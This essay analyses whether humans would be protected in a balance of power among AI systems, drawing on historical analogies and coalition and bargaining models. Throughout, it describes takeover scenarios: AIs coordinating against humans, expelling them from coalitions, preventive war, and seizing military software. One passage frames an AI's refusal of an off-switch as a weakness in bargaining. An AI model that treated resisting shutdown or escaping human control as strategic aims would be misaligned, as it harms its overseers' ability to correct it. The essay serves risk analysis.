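# What position humans would hold in a balance of power among AI systems

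## The question, and how an analogy can answer it

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no single power can dominate the rest, and the powers maintain it by resisting any that tries to. Historians and diplomats use the term for relations between states. People who write about the risks of advanced AI have borrowed it for a possible future with several very capable AI systems, none able to overpower the others. Some of these writers hope that such systems would keep one another in check, and that humans would be safe as a result. But even if the systems did check one another, humans might still fare badly, depending on what position they held among the systems.

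In 2023, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and then a director of OpenAI, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against an outcome in which strong AI is widely accessible and a balance of power, between AI systems or between humans equipped with them, keeps the law in force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, replied that there would be a balance of power among superintelligences, "but not with us in it". He argued that they could make "logical handshakes" with one another and would form a natural coalition that leaves out mammals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal version of such a handshake, in which the systems read each other's code and adopt a shared goal.

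Yudkowsky's answer has two steps. First, humans would have no place in the agreements among the AIs. Second, if nobody had managed to align the AIs (give them goals that fit human interests), protecting humans would not help their coalition achieve its goals. The second step, from exclusion to harm, is weaker. Weak parties with no say in a balance of power have sometimes come through it unharmed because their survival happened to suit somebody stronger. Others lost everything, and we need to know what made the difference to judge which group humans would resemble.

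### Powers, parties and bystanders

An AI power is an AI system, or a group of systems working toward the same goals, that is strong enough that the others must take it into account. There are therefore far fewer AI powers than running programs. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, and counted "basically 10 minds" that would get to decide almost everything. A million copies with the same goals are one power. Two systems from rival companies would also be one power if they worked together toward the same goals, even if their owners believed the systems were competing.

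A balancing party is an actor whose own strength counts in the balance, so the others court or fear it. A rough test is whether the powers would change their plans if it changed sides. A bystander is an actor that the balance affects but whose strength does not count in it. Bystanders can still matter a great deal to the powers. An oilfield, for example, can change the plans of nearby armies without being a party to the war. Saying that humans would own things the AI powers want therefore does not answer Yudkowsky, since owning them might make humans a target as easily as a partner.

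D'Angelo's question allowed for humans equipped with AI. A government that commands an obedient AI power takes part in the balance through it, for as long as the system obeys. The people who give the orders are then balancing parties, but everyone else may be a bystander, even though humans are nominally in charge. Because several billion people have unequal access to the machines, a claim about the position of "humans" can be true of only a few of them. The hardest case, and the one Yudkowsky had in mind, is the one in which the AI powers pursue their own ends and no human controls them.

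### The case for several AIs, and the doubt

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), compares a world controlled by one AI with a world of several AIs that have different goals and partial power, none able to destroy or control another. Wu judged the second world safer for humans in every case. In the worst case, the AIs rule, keep humans as slaves until they are no longer useful, and then neglect them. Wu argued that extermination is still less likely with several AIs, because an AI may try to prevent it if it expects its rivals to gain more from human extinction than it would, and because AIs that are busy with one another may leave humans time to recover some strength. In the middle case, humans join the AIs that support them against the AIs that do not. In the best case, AIs and humans agree on rules beforehand, and the other AIs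 punish or eliminate any AI that breaks them.

Wu's conclusion is comparative, and it is modest about the worst case, in which humans whom one AI spares to spite another may still be slaves. Wu sorted the cases by how kindly the AIs are disposed towards humans, but it is at least as useful to sort them by the position humans hold. In the worst case humans are something that one power denies to another, in the middle case a junior ally, and in the best case a party to the rules. These positions have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

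A broader argument for having many AIs is that they could stop any one of them from winning outright, which would make mistakes survivable. A leading AI that could beat any single rival may still lose to several together, and rivals who understand how a lead grows have good reason to combine before it is too late. If no AI can win outright, the others can contain one that turns out to have bad goals, roughly as societies contain their criminals, and developers can learn from the failure before they build its successor. Combining against a leader requires only self-interest from the AIs, but containing a bad one requires most of them to side with humans, or at least with rules that humans can live with. The prospect of containment therefore offers little comfort if nobody has solved the problem of giving AIs the right goals.

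In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the balance of power is a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. This argument does not require an AI cleverer than a clever human. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky suggested that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

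The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the premise that AIs would coordinate against humans. Karnofsky assumed this in order to see what would follow, and left the reasons for it to other essays. If the AI powers fear one another more than they gain by combining, it is a mistake to add up their strength as if they were on one side. Competition among them is also dangerous, even without a conspiracy. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith restates the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that competitors willing to sacrifice other values for power are more likely to win, so a long enough contest favours those that have sacrificed the most. For example, an AI that spends a tenth of its resources on human welfare has a tenth less to spend on its defence. Carlsmith adds that it is an open empirical question how much goodness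 reduces competitiveness; a small handicap might never matter.

So neither the hope nor the doubt holds in general. We can conclude very little from the number of AIs without specifying how conflicts among them affect the people below them.

### Five positions, three grades and three situations

History offers five rough models for a weak party among strong ones.

- A small sovereign state keeps its independence between great powers, any of which could conquer it.
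- A people outside the society of states faces a group of states that recognise one another and keep common rules among themselves, while they deal with everyone beyond the group on other terms.
- Subjects live under the rule of the powers. They may have protection because the law that shields them is one the rulers need for their own dealings, or because rival rulers need their work, taxes or loyalty.
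- Clients have a patron, a strong actor that protects them and gets something of value in return.
- A resource or a territory has no say at all. The powers fight over it, divide it or agree to leave it alone.

The models overlap, and a single group of people may fit two of them at once, but they differ in how much protection they imply for humans. Asking only whether humans would be safe hides this difference, because protection has three grades. At the lowest grade, humans survive. At the middle grade, they also keep their possessions, including homes, savings, land, power stations and farms. At the highest grade, they also govern themselves. Wu's worst case, with humans as slaves, reaches only the lowest grade. A population that lives comfortably under laws it cannot change has reached the middle one. People who say that a balance among AIs would "protect" humanity rarely say which grade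 they mean, and readers can easily mistake an argument for bare survival for an argument for self-government.

Protection also depends on what the AI powers are doing. In Carlsmith's summary of the future he finds in Yudkowsky, agents with different values "fight, they trade, maybe they merge", many of them die, and probably someone, or some set of them, wins. This gives three situations in which to test any claim of safety: while the AI powers are rivals, when they settle with one another, and when one of them wins. A claim may hold in the first and fail in the other two. Wu's AI, for example, blocks an extermination because its rival would gain by it. That motive disappears once the two reach a settlement that offsets any such gain, and once one of them has won, no rival is left to block an extermination. Protection that rests on something other than rivalry, such as a need for human labour,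 would outlast a settlement for as long as the need remained.

### What an analogy has to show

D'Angelo replied to Yudkowsky with a comparison to lawyers, and later with one to ants. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, points out that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in domains they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. The balance of power among superhuman AIs is such a domain because nobody has observed one, so it was reasonable for D'Angelo to use analogies.

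An argument by analogy takes a familiar case (the source) that resembles an unfamiliar one (the target) in certain known ways, notes that the source has some further feature, and infers that the target has it too. Counting the resemblances is a bad way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives Bartha's alternative, which has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. It also requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference between the cases in a feature on which the connection depends.

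To apply this to a historical comparison, we need to know what caused the weak party's safety or ruin and what condition that cause depended on, and we need a reason to think the condition would hold for humans among AI powers. The last requirement is a little stricter than Bartha's, which is that the connection could hold in the target case. That is enough to make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but a prediction needs some reason to think the connection would hold.

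The test also answers many objections, because a difference between AI powers and the states of eighteenth-century Europe matters only if the cause depended on the feature that differs. AI powers would have no capitals, royal marriages or winter quarters, for example, but the analogy fails on those grounds only if the cause depended on one of them.

A striking similarity can fail the test completely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and one might infer that simple life could exist on Mars, which is also frozen. But the microbes live in the lakes in spite of the cold, not because of it. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. If similarity were what counted, the lakes would be stronger evidence for life on Mars now than for life on Mars then, even though the cold is a reason to expect less life.

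D'Angelo's ant analogy fails in a similar way. He wrote that he would kill an ant that got into his house but wouldn't waste time trying to kill all the ants outside, and suggested that a powerful AI might treat humans with the same indifference. The ants outside survive because killing them all would be more trouble than they will ever cause him. That depends on their being harmless to him, and Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt that humans would be harmless to an AI, since they could build another superintelligence. The analogy might be rescued, for instance if an AI could easily stop humans from building one, as D'Angelo thought it could. But the argument would then rest on how easily the AI could stop them, and the comparison with ants would no longer support it.

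Mistakes of this kind are easiest to make in an unfamiliar field. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), when researchers ask people to sort physics problems, novices group the problems that have blocks on an inclined plane, while expert physicists group those that the same principle solves. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. With humans and AIs, the surface features are strength and weakness. Each of the five models has a strong side and a weak side, so each seems to fit at first glance. The most obvious thing humans would share with a small state among great powers is weakness, but weakness never protected a small state. Like the cold in the Antarctic lakes, it was a condition that whatever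 kept such states alive had to work against.

When a comparison fails the test, we lose one reason to expect a result, but the result could still happen. For example, if the cause that saved small states depended on something humans would lack, the survival of those states would not be a reason to expect humans to fare as well, though there may be other reasons to expect it.

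## Humans as a small sovereign state

If weakness never kept a small state alive, its safety must have come from how stronger states dealt with one another. Rivals may defend a small state because its capture would strengthen an enemy (denial). If the small state has enough weight to decide a contest, rivals court it, or at least avoid driving it to the other side (tipping). But powers can also keep the balance by each taking an equivalent share of a weaker party's land (compensation), which can destroy the small state.

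A power that fears a rival's gain can prevent it (denial) or demand an equal gain for itself (compensation), and a small state's fate depends largely on which is easier for the powers. Wu's worst case, in which one AI spares humans to spite another, is a case of denial. Comparing a state that the powers divided with one that they mostly left alone helps show how reassuring that case should be.

### Poland

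In the mid-eighteenth century, Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe and one of the easiest to paralyse, because a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, with a veto. This suited its neighbours, and in 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the Polish constitution as it was.

The first partition of Poland grew out of Russia's war with the Ottoman Empire, which began in 1768. Russia was winning, and Austria feared Russian gains on the Danube enough to threaten war. Frederick II of Prussia wanted neither a general war nor a much stronger Russia, so he promoted a settlement in which Russia would take land from Poland instead of on the Danube, and Austria and Prussia would take matching shares. The three powers signed in August 1772, and Poland lost a little under a third of its land and about a third of its people. Prussia's share was the smallest in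 area, but it was disproportionately valuable because it joined Brandenburg to East Prussia.

Poland then tried to recover, and the attempt hastened its end. While Russia was busy with another Ottoman war, the Sejm voted for a much larger army, and the constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790 to gain help against Austria and Russia, and Poland briefly came close to being a balancing party. Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792 and invaded Poland in May. Prussia refused to honour the alliance and in January 1793 joined Russia in a second partition, claiming its share partly as compensation for its war against revolutionary France. Austria got nothing that year and resented it. After the defeat of a Polish rising in 1794, all three powers divided what remained in 1795.

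Each power's share of Poland offset what the others gained, so none of them had to fight to stop the others from taking theirs. This depended on three conditions: the land could be divided along the powers' existing borders, the powers could compare the shares well enough to agree on them, and nobody outside the bargain cared enough about Poland to go to war for it.

Poland lost its self-government entirely. Most Poles lived on as subjects of the three monarchies, which wanted taxpayers and recruits, and many kept their property. Their survival therefore owed little to the balance of power, since under the logic of compensation the monarchies could still have emptied the land if they had wanted to.

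### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, is the usual example of a weak state that survived between empires. In the 1890s Britain held Burma and much of the Malay Peninsula, and France held Vietnam and Cambodia. Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, used both powers' archives and found that they settled Siam's future in London and Paris without consulting the Siamese government.

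Britain came to Siam's defence late and for only part of its territory. In 1892 the Siamese legation in London asked for a limited British protectorate, and then for a treaty in which Britain would protect Siam against annexation and Siam would cede no land without British approval. Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, refused both. When France set out to take the land east of the Mekong in 1893, British officials advised Siam to give in "and save the rest". French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok in July. Siam asked about naval support, and Rosebery told the British minister in Bangkok to dispel any idea of joint action to defend the city.

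About two weeks later Britain was threatening France with war. France had indicated that it might drop a claim on the Upper Mekong if Britain would let it annex Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces close to Bangkok. As Jeshurun reads the private papers, Rosebery was troubled by the prospect of France within reach of the capital, not by the loss of Siamese land. He told the prime minister, Gladstone, that a French Siam would put another great military power on the eastern frontier of British India and a French tariff wall around a trade that Britain practically monopolized. France backed down over the two provinces. In the treaty of October 1893, reproduced in the Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty and Convention between France and Siam*, Siam renounced the left bank of the Mekong and promised to build no fortified posts in Battambang or Siem Reap, but it kept both provinces.

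Even then Britain might have agreed to partition Siam, as Poland had been partitioned. In August 1894 Rosebery's successor, Lord Kimberley, set out three courses. Britain could abandon Siam, in which case France would probably get the whole country and Britain would take the rest of the Malay Peninsula. It could guarantee Siam's independence together with France. Or it could declare a protectorate, which would need a considerable military force. Kimberley preferred the guarantee. Jeshurun credits the Siamese with some influence on what followed. A month earlier a report that Prince Svasti was negotiating for a French protectorate had alarmed London, and the legation kept hinting at the same possibility. Siam was too weak to resist France, but Britain very much wanted to keep it from surrendering.

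Britain and France struck the bargain in January 1896. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American embassy in Paris, gives the full text. Each power agreed not to move armed forces into the basin of the Menam (the river of Bangkok, now usually called the Chao Phraya) and some neighbouring areas without the other's consent. Neither would seek privileges there that the other did not share, or help a third power do what they had both renounced. They did not promise to defend Siam, and Francis Bertie, a senior Foreign Office official, later said that they had not promised to defend the Menam valley itself either.

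In a public despatch printed in The London Gazette in January 1896, Lord Salisbury, by then prime minister and foreign secretary, explained why the declaration covered only part of the kingdom. He insisted that the King of Siam's title to the rest was just as good, and said he had chosen the Menam area because it "affects our interests as a commercial nation". In private, he and the French ambassador agreed that neither power would encourage its subjects' ventures in the parts of Siam bordering the other's possessions. Within weeks, the Siamese tested his assurances by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as commissioners near the French border. The Foreign Office told them that Britain would not allow it.

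Over the next thirteen years Siam lost several territories outside the protected zone, though it kept others. In February 1904 it ceded land on the right bank of the Mekong and south of the Dangrek mountains to France, according to the *Counter-Memorial*, a pleading in a later border case before the International Court of Justice. Two months later, Britain and France confirmed the core of the 1896 bargain and recognised each other's influence on either side of the Menam basin in the *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* (1905). In 1907 France obtained Battambang and Siem Reap, the provinces over which Britain had threatened war in 1893. Britain no longer had the same reason to keep France from taking them, because it had since settled with France and secured the valley.

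Siam got something in return for its losses. In the transfer of 1907, France agreed to put its Asian subjects in Siam under Siamese courts. The reference series Country Studies describes that transfer as a forced surrender, whereas Jeshurun calls it a proper negotiation. In 1909 Siam gave up its rights over four Malay states. In exchange, Britain placed its subjects under Siamese law and lent Siam £4 million, as *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations 1900-1909* reports. That deal began with a proposal from Siam's general adviser, Edward Strobel. *Negotiations Regarding Cession of Siamese Malay States* (Numnonda, 1967) calls the proposal a stroke of luck for the British.

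In central Siam, the powers' desire to keep each other out preserved even self-government, while at the edges they took territory. Britain protected the areas it could not accept under French control, for as long as that remained the case. Dividing Poland gave Russia common frontiers with Prussia and Austria, which the three monarchies accepted in order to gain land. Britain, by contrast, wanted to avoid a common frontier with France, and it valued a neutral Menam valley open to both powers' trade more than half of a divided one.

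### When a small weight decides

Siam was never strong enough to change the outcome of a war between Britain and France, but some small states could change the outcome of a war between larger powers. In 1703, during the War of the Spanish Succession, the Duke of Savoy left the French side for the alliance against France, and the peace of 1713 gave him Sicily and a royal title.

A commenter on the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applied the same idea to humans. The commenter wrote that there is probably a level of AI that humans could neither control nor defeat, but at which they could still decide the outcome of a conflict between two such AIs by siding with one. The claim is plausible, but it leaves open how much strength humans would need and what the winning AI would do with them afterwards.

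A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin helps with both questions. Their paper *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) studies politics where nobody can enforce promises, as in a junta or a dictator's inner circle. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest, who then get nothing. But the members of a winning group know that this can happen again among themselves, so a group lasts only if no smaller group within it could expel the others and then last itself. Members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the group's total power to be as small as possible. The group that forms has the least total power of all those that can both win and last.

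Under this rule, two members of unequal strength never last as a pair, because the stronger one holds more than half the power and expels the weaker. Three members last if none is stronger than the other two together. In one of the paper's examples, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 expel a fourth with a power of 10. The strongest member could offer any two of the others a place in a new group, but they would refuse, since it could expel them both once the third was gone.

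Acemoglu and colleagues did not write about AI, but this example applies their rule to AI powers with invented strengths. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner, so all three stay together. Now add humans with a strength of 0.5. Any group of humans and two AIs would contain an AI stronger than its partners combined, so it would not last. The three AIs hold 12 of the total 12.5 and still form a lasting group, so they expel the humans.

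With humans at 1.5 the total is 13.5, and a group needs more than 6.75 to win. Pairs of AIs have enough but do not last. That leaves these groups of three:

| Group | Total strength | Strongest member against the other two | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 3 and 4 | 8.5 | 4 against 4.5 | Yes |
| Humans, 3 and 5 | 9.5 | 5 against 4.5 | No |
| Humans, 4 and 5 | 10.5 | 5 against 5.5 | Yes |
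| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 5 against 7 | Yes |

The lasting group with the least total strength consists of the humans and the two weaker AIs, and it expels the strongest AI. The threshold for humans is 1, the gap between the two weaker AIs. Below it, the AI of strength 4 could expel both the humans and the AI of strength 3, and the group would not last. (The gap between the two stronger AIs also happens to be 1. Where the gaps differ, humans who are weaker than every AI need to exceed only the smallest one.)

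In this model, humans need only enough strength to make up the difference between two AIs, which is far less than the strength of either. If the two were almost equal, humans would need very little. A close balance among the AI powers would therefore favour humans, as its supporters hope.

The model also covers what happens after a victory. Suppose two AIs have strengths of 4 and 5, and humans have 1.5. Humans could help the weaker AI destroy the stronger one, as the commenter imagined, but they would then be alone with an AI more than twice as strong as they are. According to the rule, they should refuse. An AI should also refuse a similar offer from the other AI if it would be the weaker of the two afterwards, so all three remain. If humans had only 0.5, they and the weaker AI together could not match the AI of strength 5, which could then expel them both. The weaker AI therefore has its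 own reason to want humans to stay strong.

These results assume that strengths stay fixed. Suppose the three AIs in the table grow at the same rate while humans stay at 1.5. Once the AIs have grown by more than half, the gaps between them exceed 1.5 and the AIs can expel the humans, even though no AI has gained on another in relative terms. An AI that foresees this may never ally with humans. If the weakest AI helped remove the strongest, for example, it would be left with a partner stronger than itself, which the humans would soon be too weak to restrain.

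### Bargaining with a party that is losing strength

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* approaches a similar problem through the theory of war. If two sides fight over a pot of resources, the winner takes the pot, less a fraction *d* that the war destroys. A side that wins with probability *p* can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot from war, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is better for both. For example, if the chances are even and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side can expect 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so both do better under any split that gives each more than 0.4.

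In this theory, rational parties go to war if they disagree about *p* or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. When they disagree, there may be no split that both would accept. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 0.56, and no division of the pot gives both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely between humans and AIs. Test scores are a poor guide to the odds in a war, and there is no record of earlier wars between them to learn from. Each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff. Humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

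Shifting power makes a bargain hard to keep even if both sides agree about the odds of winning a war. Suppose humans and an AI divide a new pot worth 1 each year for four years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of each pot. Humans have an even chance of winning a war now but only one chance in ten from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 a year to them, or 1.6 over the four years. If they don't fight, the most the AI can give them this year is the whole pot, which is 1. In each later year, war would be worth only 0.08 to them, so an AI that bargains hard need give them no more than that. Their total would be 1.24, which is less than the 1.6 they could expect from fighting now. The AI could promise them more in later years, but by then nobody could make it keep the promise.

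The humans therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein's examples of this preventive motive include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Russia's invasion of Poland is arguably another, since it came a year after reforms that would have made Poland harder to control. Gradual change is less dangerous, because the parties can adjust their bargain as they go. But Goldstein expects the abilities of AI systems to rise in jumps, and perhaps faster once AIs improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting an AI improve itself would weaken humans in the same way.

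Goldstein's analysis covers two parties and AIs of roughly human-level power. A system far stronger than humans would lose almost nothing by fighting them, so it would have no motive to make a deal. Having several AI powers could help with the problem of trust, because a second AI might punish the first for breaking its word. Siamese diplomats had something like this in mind when they hinted that they would not object to Siam becoming a second Belgium, a country whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed. But a guarantee works only if the guarantor loses something when another power breaks the promise, so humans who rely on a guarantor are again relying on denial.

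### How well humans fit the part

Siam's location gave Britain its military reason to keep France out. AI powers seem unlikely to have a similar reason to protect humans. Copies of one system may run in many countries, and a rival's copies may run in the next building, so humans would have no land separating the powers. Goldstein suggests that AIs may not value territory much and might fight mainly over information and control of networks. Britain's commercial reason is more applicable. An AI power might well defend a chip factory or a power station if capturing it would put a rival ahead. That would protect the factory and perhaps the people who run it. People who own nothing of the kind would be left undefended, as Siam's outlying provinces were.

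Humans start with far more armed force than Siam had. In 1894 Kimberley told Prince Svasti not to waste money on an army that could never resist France. Humans have large armies and nuclear weapons, which could give them real influence in a contest between AIs as long as the weapons remain under human control. But modern forces run on software, and a capable AI might be able to take control of some of them or disable them.

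A small state normally has one government that can make a treaty and change sides. Humans have almost two hundred governments, and companies control much of the computing power. In the example above, humans have the full 1.5 to bargain with only if they act together. If half of it always sided with the strongest AI, the remaining humans would bring 0.75, which is less than the gap of 1, and the AIs would expel them. AI powers would also benefit from human disunity, as Russia and Prussia did from the Polish veto, and would probably have better means of encouraging it.

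Alliances require two things that humans may lack, an alternative partner and the ability to make promises that their partner can believe. The research group Forethought illustrates the first in its advice to today's middle powers, such as Britain and Japan. It argues that these countries can insist on continued access to advanced American AI only if turning to China is a credible alternative, and that their leverage falls as they wait because the United States pulls further ahead. Humans among AI powers would be in a similar position, but their leverage would fall much faster if the AIs improved quickly.

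The problem of believable promises may be worse. In the coalition model, with humans at 1.5, the two weaker AIs, of strength 3 and 4, already have a majority without humans. They need humans only because they cannot trust each other, since the stronger would later turn on the weaker if humans did not restrain it. If the AIs could bind themselves through the "logical handshakes" that Yudkowsky described, they would not need that restraint, and the smallest winning coalition would be the two AIs alone. Humans cannot open their minds for inspection in the same way. Humans can therefore tip the balance only if AI powers remain about as bad at keeping promises to one another as human states are, which is an open question.

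Humans most closely resemble a small state in having resources that stronger powers could divide among themselves as compensation. Computing power, energy and factories are easier to count and divide than eighteenth-century provinces were, and AI powers that can make binding commitments would find it easier to agree on shares and keep to them.

### What to expect under rivalry, settlement and victory

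By this analogy, humans would have real but uneven protection while the AI powers are rivals. Humans would probably survive, at least those whose capture or destruction would help one power against another, and they would keep the possessions that no power could safely let a rival take. They could expect to govern themselves only while their strength exceeds the difference in strength between two AI powers, or while every power would rather leave them alone than take the trouble to run their affairs. Rivalry can also end this protection early, because a power that cannot defend a human factory may destroy it to keep a rival from capturing it.

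A settlement among the AI powers looks more dangerous for humans than rivalry between them. Poland lost its first provinces in an agreement meant to prevent a war, and Siam lost Battambang and Siem Reap after Britain and France had settled their dispute. On this analogy, AI powers would divide human possessions among themselves and end human self-government, except where they found a neutral zone more useful than their shares of it. Central Siam was such a zone, but humans have no obvious equivalent. The balance of power gives no reason to expect that humans would survive or that they would not. Poles survived because their new rulers wanted them as subjects, and AI powers might not want human subjects.

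If one AI power wins, the rivalry ends, and denial and tipping end with it. No rival is left to demand a share. Napoleon annexed the Kingdom of Holland in 1810, at the height of his power on the Continent, although he had put his own brother on its throne four years earlier. What humans kept after such a victory would depend on what the winner wanted.

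## Humans as a people outside the society of states

Poland and Siam both lost land, but their stronger neighbours recognised both as states. The partitioning powers made the Polish Sejm ratify the treaty of 1772, and Lord Salisbury publicly affirmed the King of Siam's title to his outer provinces. Most of the peoples Europeans met overseas lacked standing, meaning that the European powers did not recognise them as parties to which the powers' own rules and agreements applied.

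Powers that compete for the same land want a rule about who gets what, so that they can avoid fighting over it. Only a people with standing can appeal to the rule or complain when someone breaks it. For any other people, the rule just divides their land among the powers and settles which power will deal with them. It may keep the peace among the powers, as they intended, and still leave the people on the land worse off. A power that respects its rival's share has given up interfering there, so the people can no longer rely on denial, which kept France out of central Siam.

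### Title to land that other people lived on

In 1773 and 1775 American colonists bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations, in what are now Illinois and Indiana. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* tells what followed. William M'Intosh bought the same land from the United States government in 1818, and the heirs of one of the first buyers, Thomas Johnson, sued him for it. (According to NYU Law, the two properties apparently did not overlap, and the parties wanted a general ruling on which kind of title came first.)

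In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court decided for M'Intosh. Chief Justice John Marshall presented the governing rule as a principle that European governments could all accept, so that they would not go to war over a continent they all wanted. Under the rule, discovery gave title to the government whose subjects had made it, against all other European governments. That government alone could then acquire the land from its inhabitants, and its relations with them were its own affair: "no other power could interpose between them."

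The native inhabitants kept a right to occupy the land and use it as they liked. But they could lawfully sell it only to the discoverer, who could also end their right by conquest.

Marshall's examples show how little it mattered who held the land. In 1763 Britain gave up its claims west of the Mississippi to France, although it held no land there. France would have treated any later British attempt to buy land there from the Indians as an invasion. Forty years later the United States bought Louisiana from France. Marshall described the tribes who occupied nearly all of it as "in fact independent", and added that any intrusion by another power would justify war. Their independence did not prevent the sale, and the rule deterred any power that might have helped them.

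He also had to explain why the usual law of conquest did not apply. Under that law, he said, a conquered people become subjects and keep their property, because public opinion demands it and a conqueror who ignores public opinion endangers his own power. Speaking for the conqueror's own court, he made an exception for the Indians, whom he called fierce savages, arguing that they could neither mix with the conquerors nor live under them as a separate people.

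The rule was probably less uniform than Marshall described. The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), found that English colonists had generally treated Indians as owners and bought land from them, and that lawyers began to speak of a mere right of occupancy only towards the end of the eighteenth century. Marshall himself wrote that the crown reserved the western lands for the Indians in its proclamation of 1763 because it wanted to calm peoples who were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded as formidable enemies". The colonists and the crown treated Native nations more like owners while those nations were dangerous, and the doctrine that reduced them to occupants took hold as the danger passed.

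### The Berlin conference

Europeans wrote a similar rule for Africa sixty years later. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists the fourteen states that met in Berlin from November 1884: Germany, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden-Norway, the United Kingdom, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. They agreed on how a power could make a claim that the others would respect, and they consulted no African representatives. They did not draw borders across the continent, contrary to a common belief.

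The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* sets out its rules on occupation in two short articles. Under Article 34, a power that took new land on the African coast, or set up a protectorate there, had to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. Under Article 35, it had to maintain enough authority in the places it occupied to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. Neither article required it to notify the inhabitants or ask for their consent. John Kasson, an American delegate, suggested a test of native consent, but the conference did not adopt it.

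The signatories also took on different duties in the Act towards one another and towards Africans. Article 12 bound them to try mediation before going to war with one another over the Congo territories. In Article 6 they promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", improve their well-being and help suppress slavery. Africans were not parties to this promise and could not enforce it. The powers recognised the Congo as the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents then forced the Congolese to gather rubber by taking hostages, mutilating people and killing them. That regime ended in 1908, when Belgium took over the territory after a long campaign by critics in Britain and America.

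Formal recognition as a sovereign state gave only limited protection. Article 1 of the Berlin Act extended free trade to the East African coast only where an independent sovereign state approved, which in practice chiefly meant the Sultan of Zanzibar. In 1886 Britain and Germany agreed between themselves to recognize his mainland territory as mostly a coastal strip ten miles deep, and they divided the interior into spheres of influence. In 1890 Zanzibar itself became a British protectorate.

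Lawyers have given the Berlin conference more importance than historians have, as Craven observes in *Between law and history*. Its rule on occupation covered only the coasts, and powers often claimed land in the interior without meeting it, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. Pairs of powers set most of the borders in later agreements, so the Act may have caused less of the partition than its fame suggests. But those agreements also left Africans out, so the mechanism does not depend on how much the conference mattered.

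### Two sets of rules, and a way in

Edward Keene argues in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002) that this division shaped the whole international order. Within Europe, states aimed at toleration, recognising one another as equal and independent and leaving one another's internal affairs alone. Elsewhere, Europeans aimed to spread what they called civilization, and were willing to divide sovereignty to do so. A local ruler might keep his throne while a European power controlled his foreign relations. Nuzzo describes in *Colonial Law* how the Berlin conference led to a separate body of law for colonies, which jurists justified by the supposedly different nature of Africa and its people.

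The boundary between the two orders could move. Gerrit Gong, in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984), reconstructed the test for admission. A country had to protect life, property and trade, especially those of foreigners. It also needed a working government able to defend itself, published laws and fair courts, permanent diplomatic relations, and respect for international law, including the laws of war. Finally, it had to give up customs that Europeans found barbarous. Until a country passed, the powers kept their own citizens out of its courts, a privilege known as extraterritoriality. *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* describes it as a condition they imposed on China and other countries for an alleged lack of civilization. The Siamese were trying to end the same privilege when they bargained over jurisdiction in 1907 and 1909.

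Japan accepted treaties of this kind in the 1850s. It then adopted Western-style legal codes and a constitution, and it became expert in the powers' own law, which is how Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, explains its rise. It also built a modern army and navy, and the Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo thought the army had mattered more. He complained in 1906 that the Westerner had thought Japan barbarous while it was at peace, and "calls her civilized since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields" (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog).

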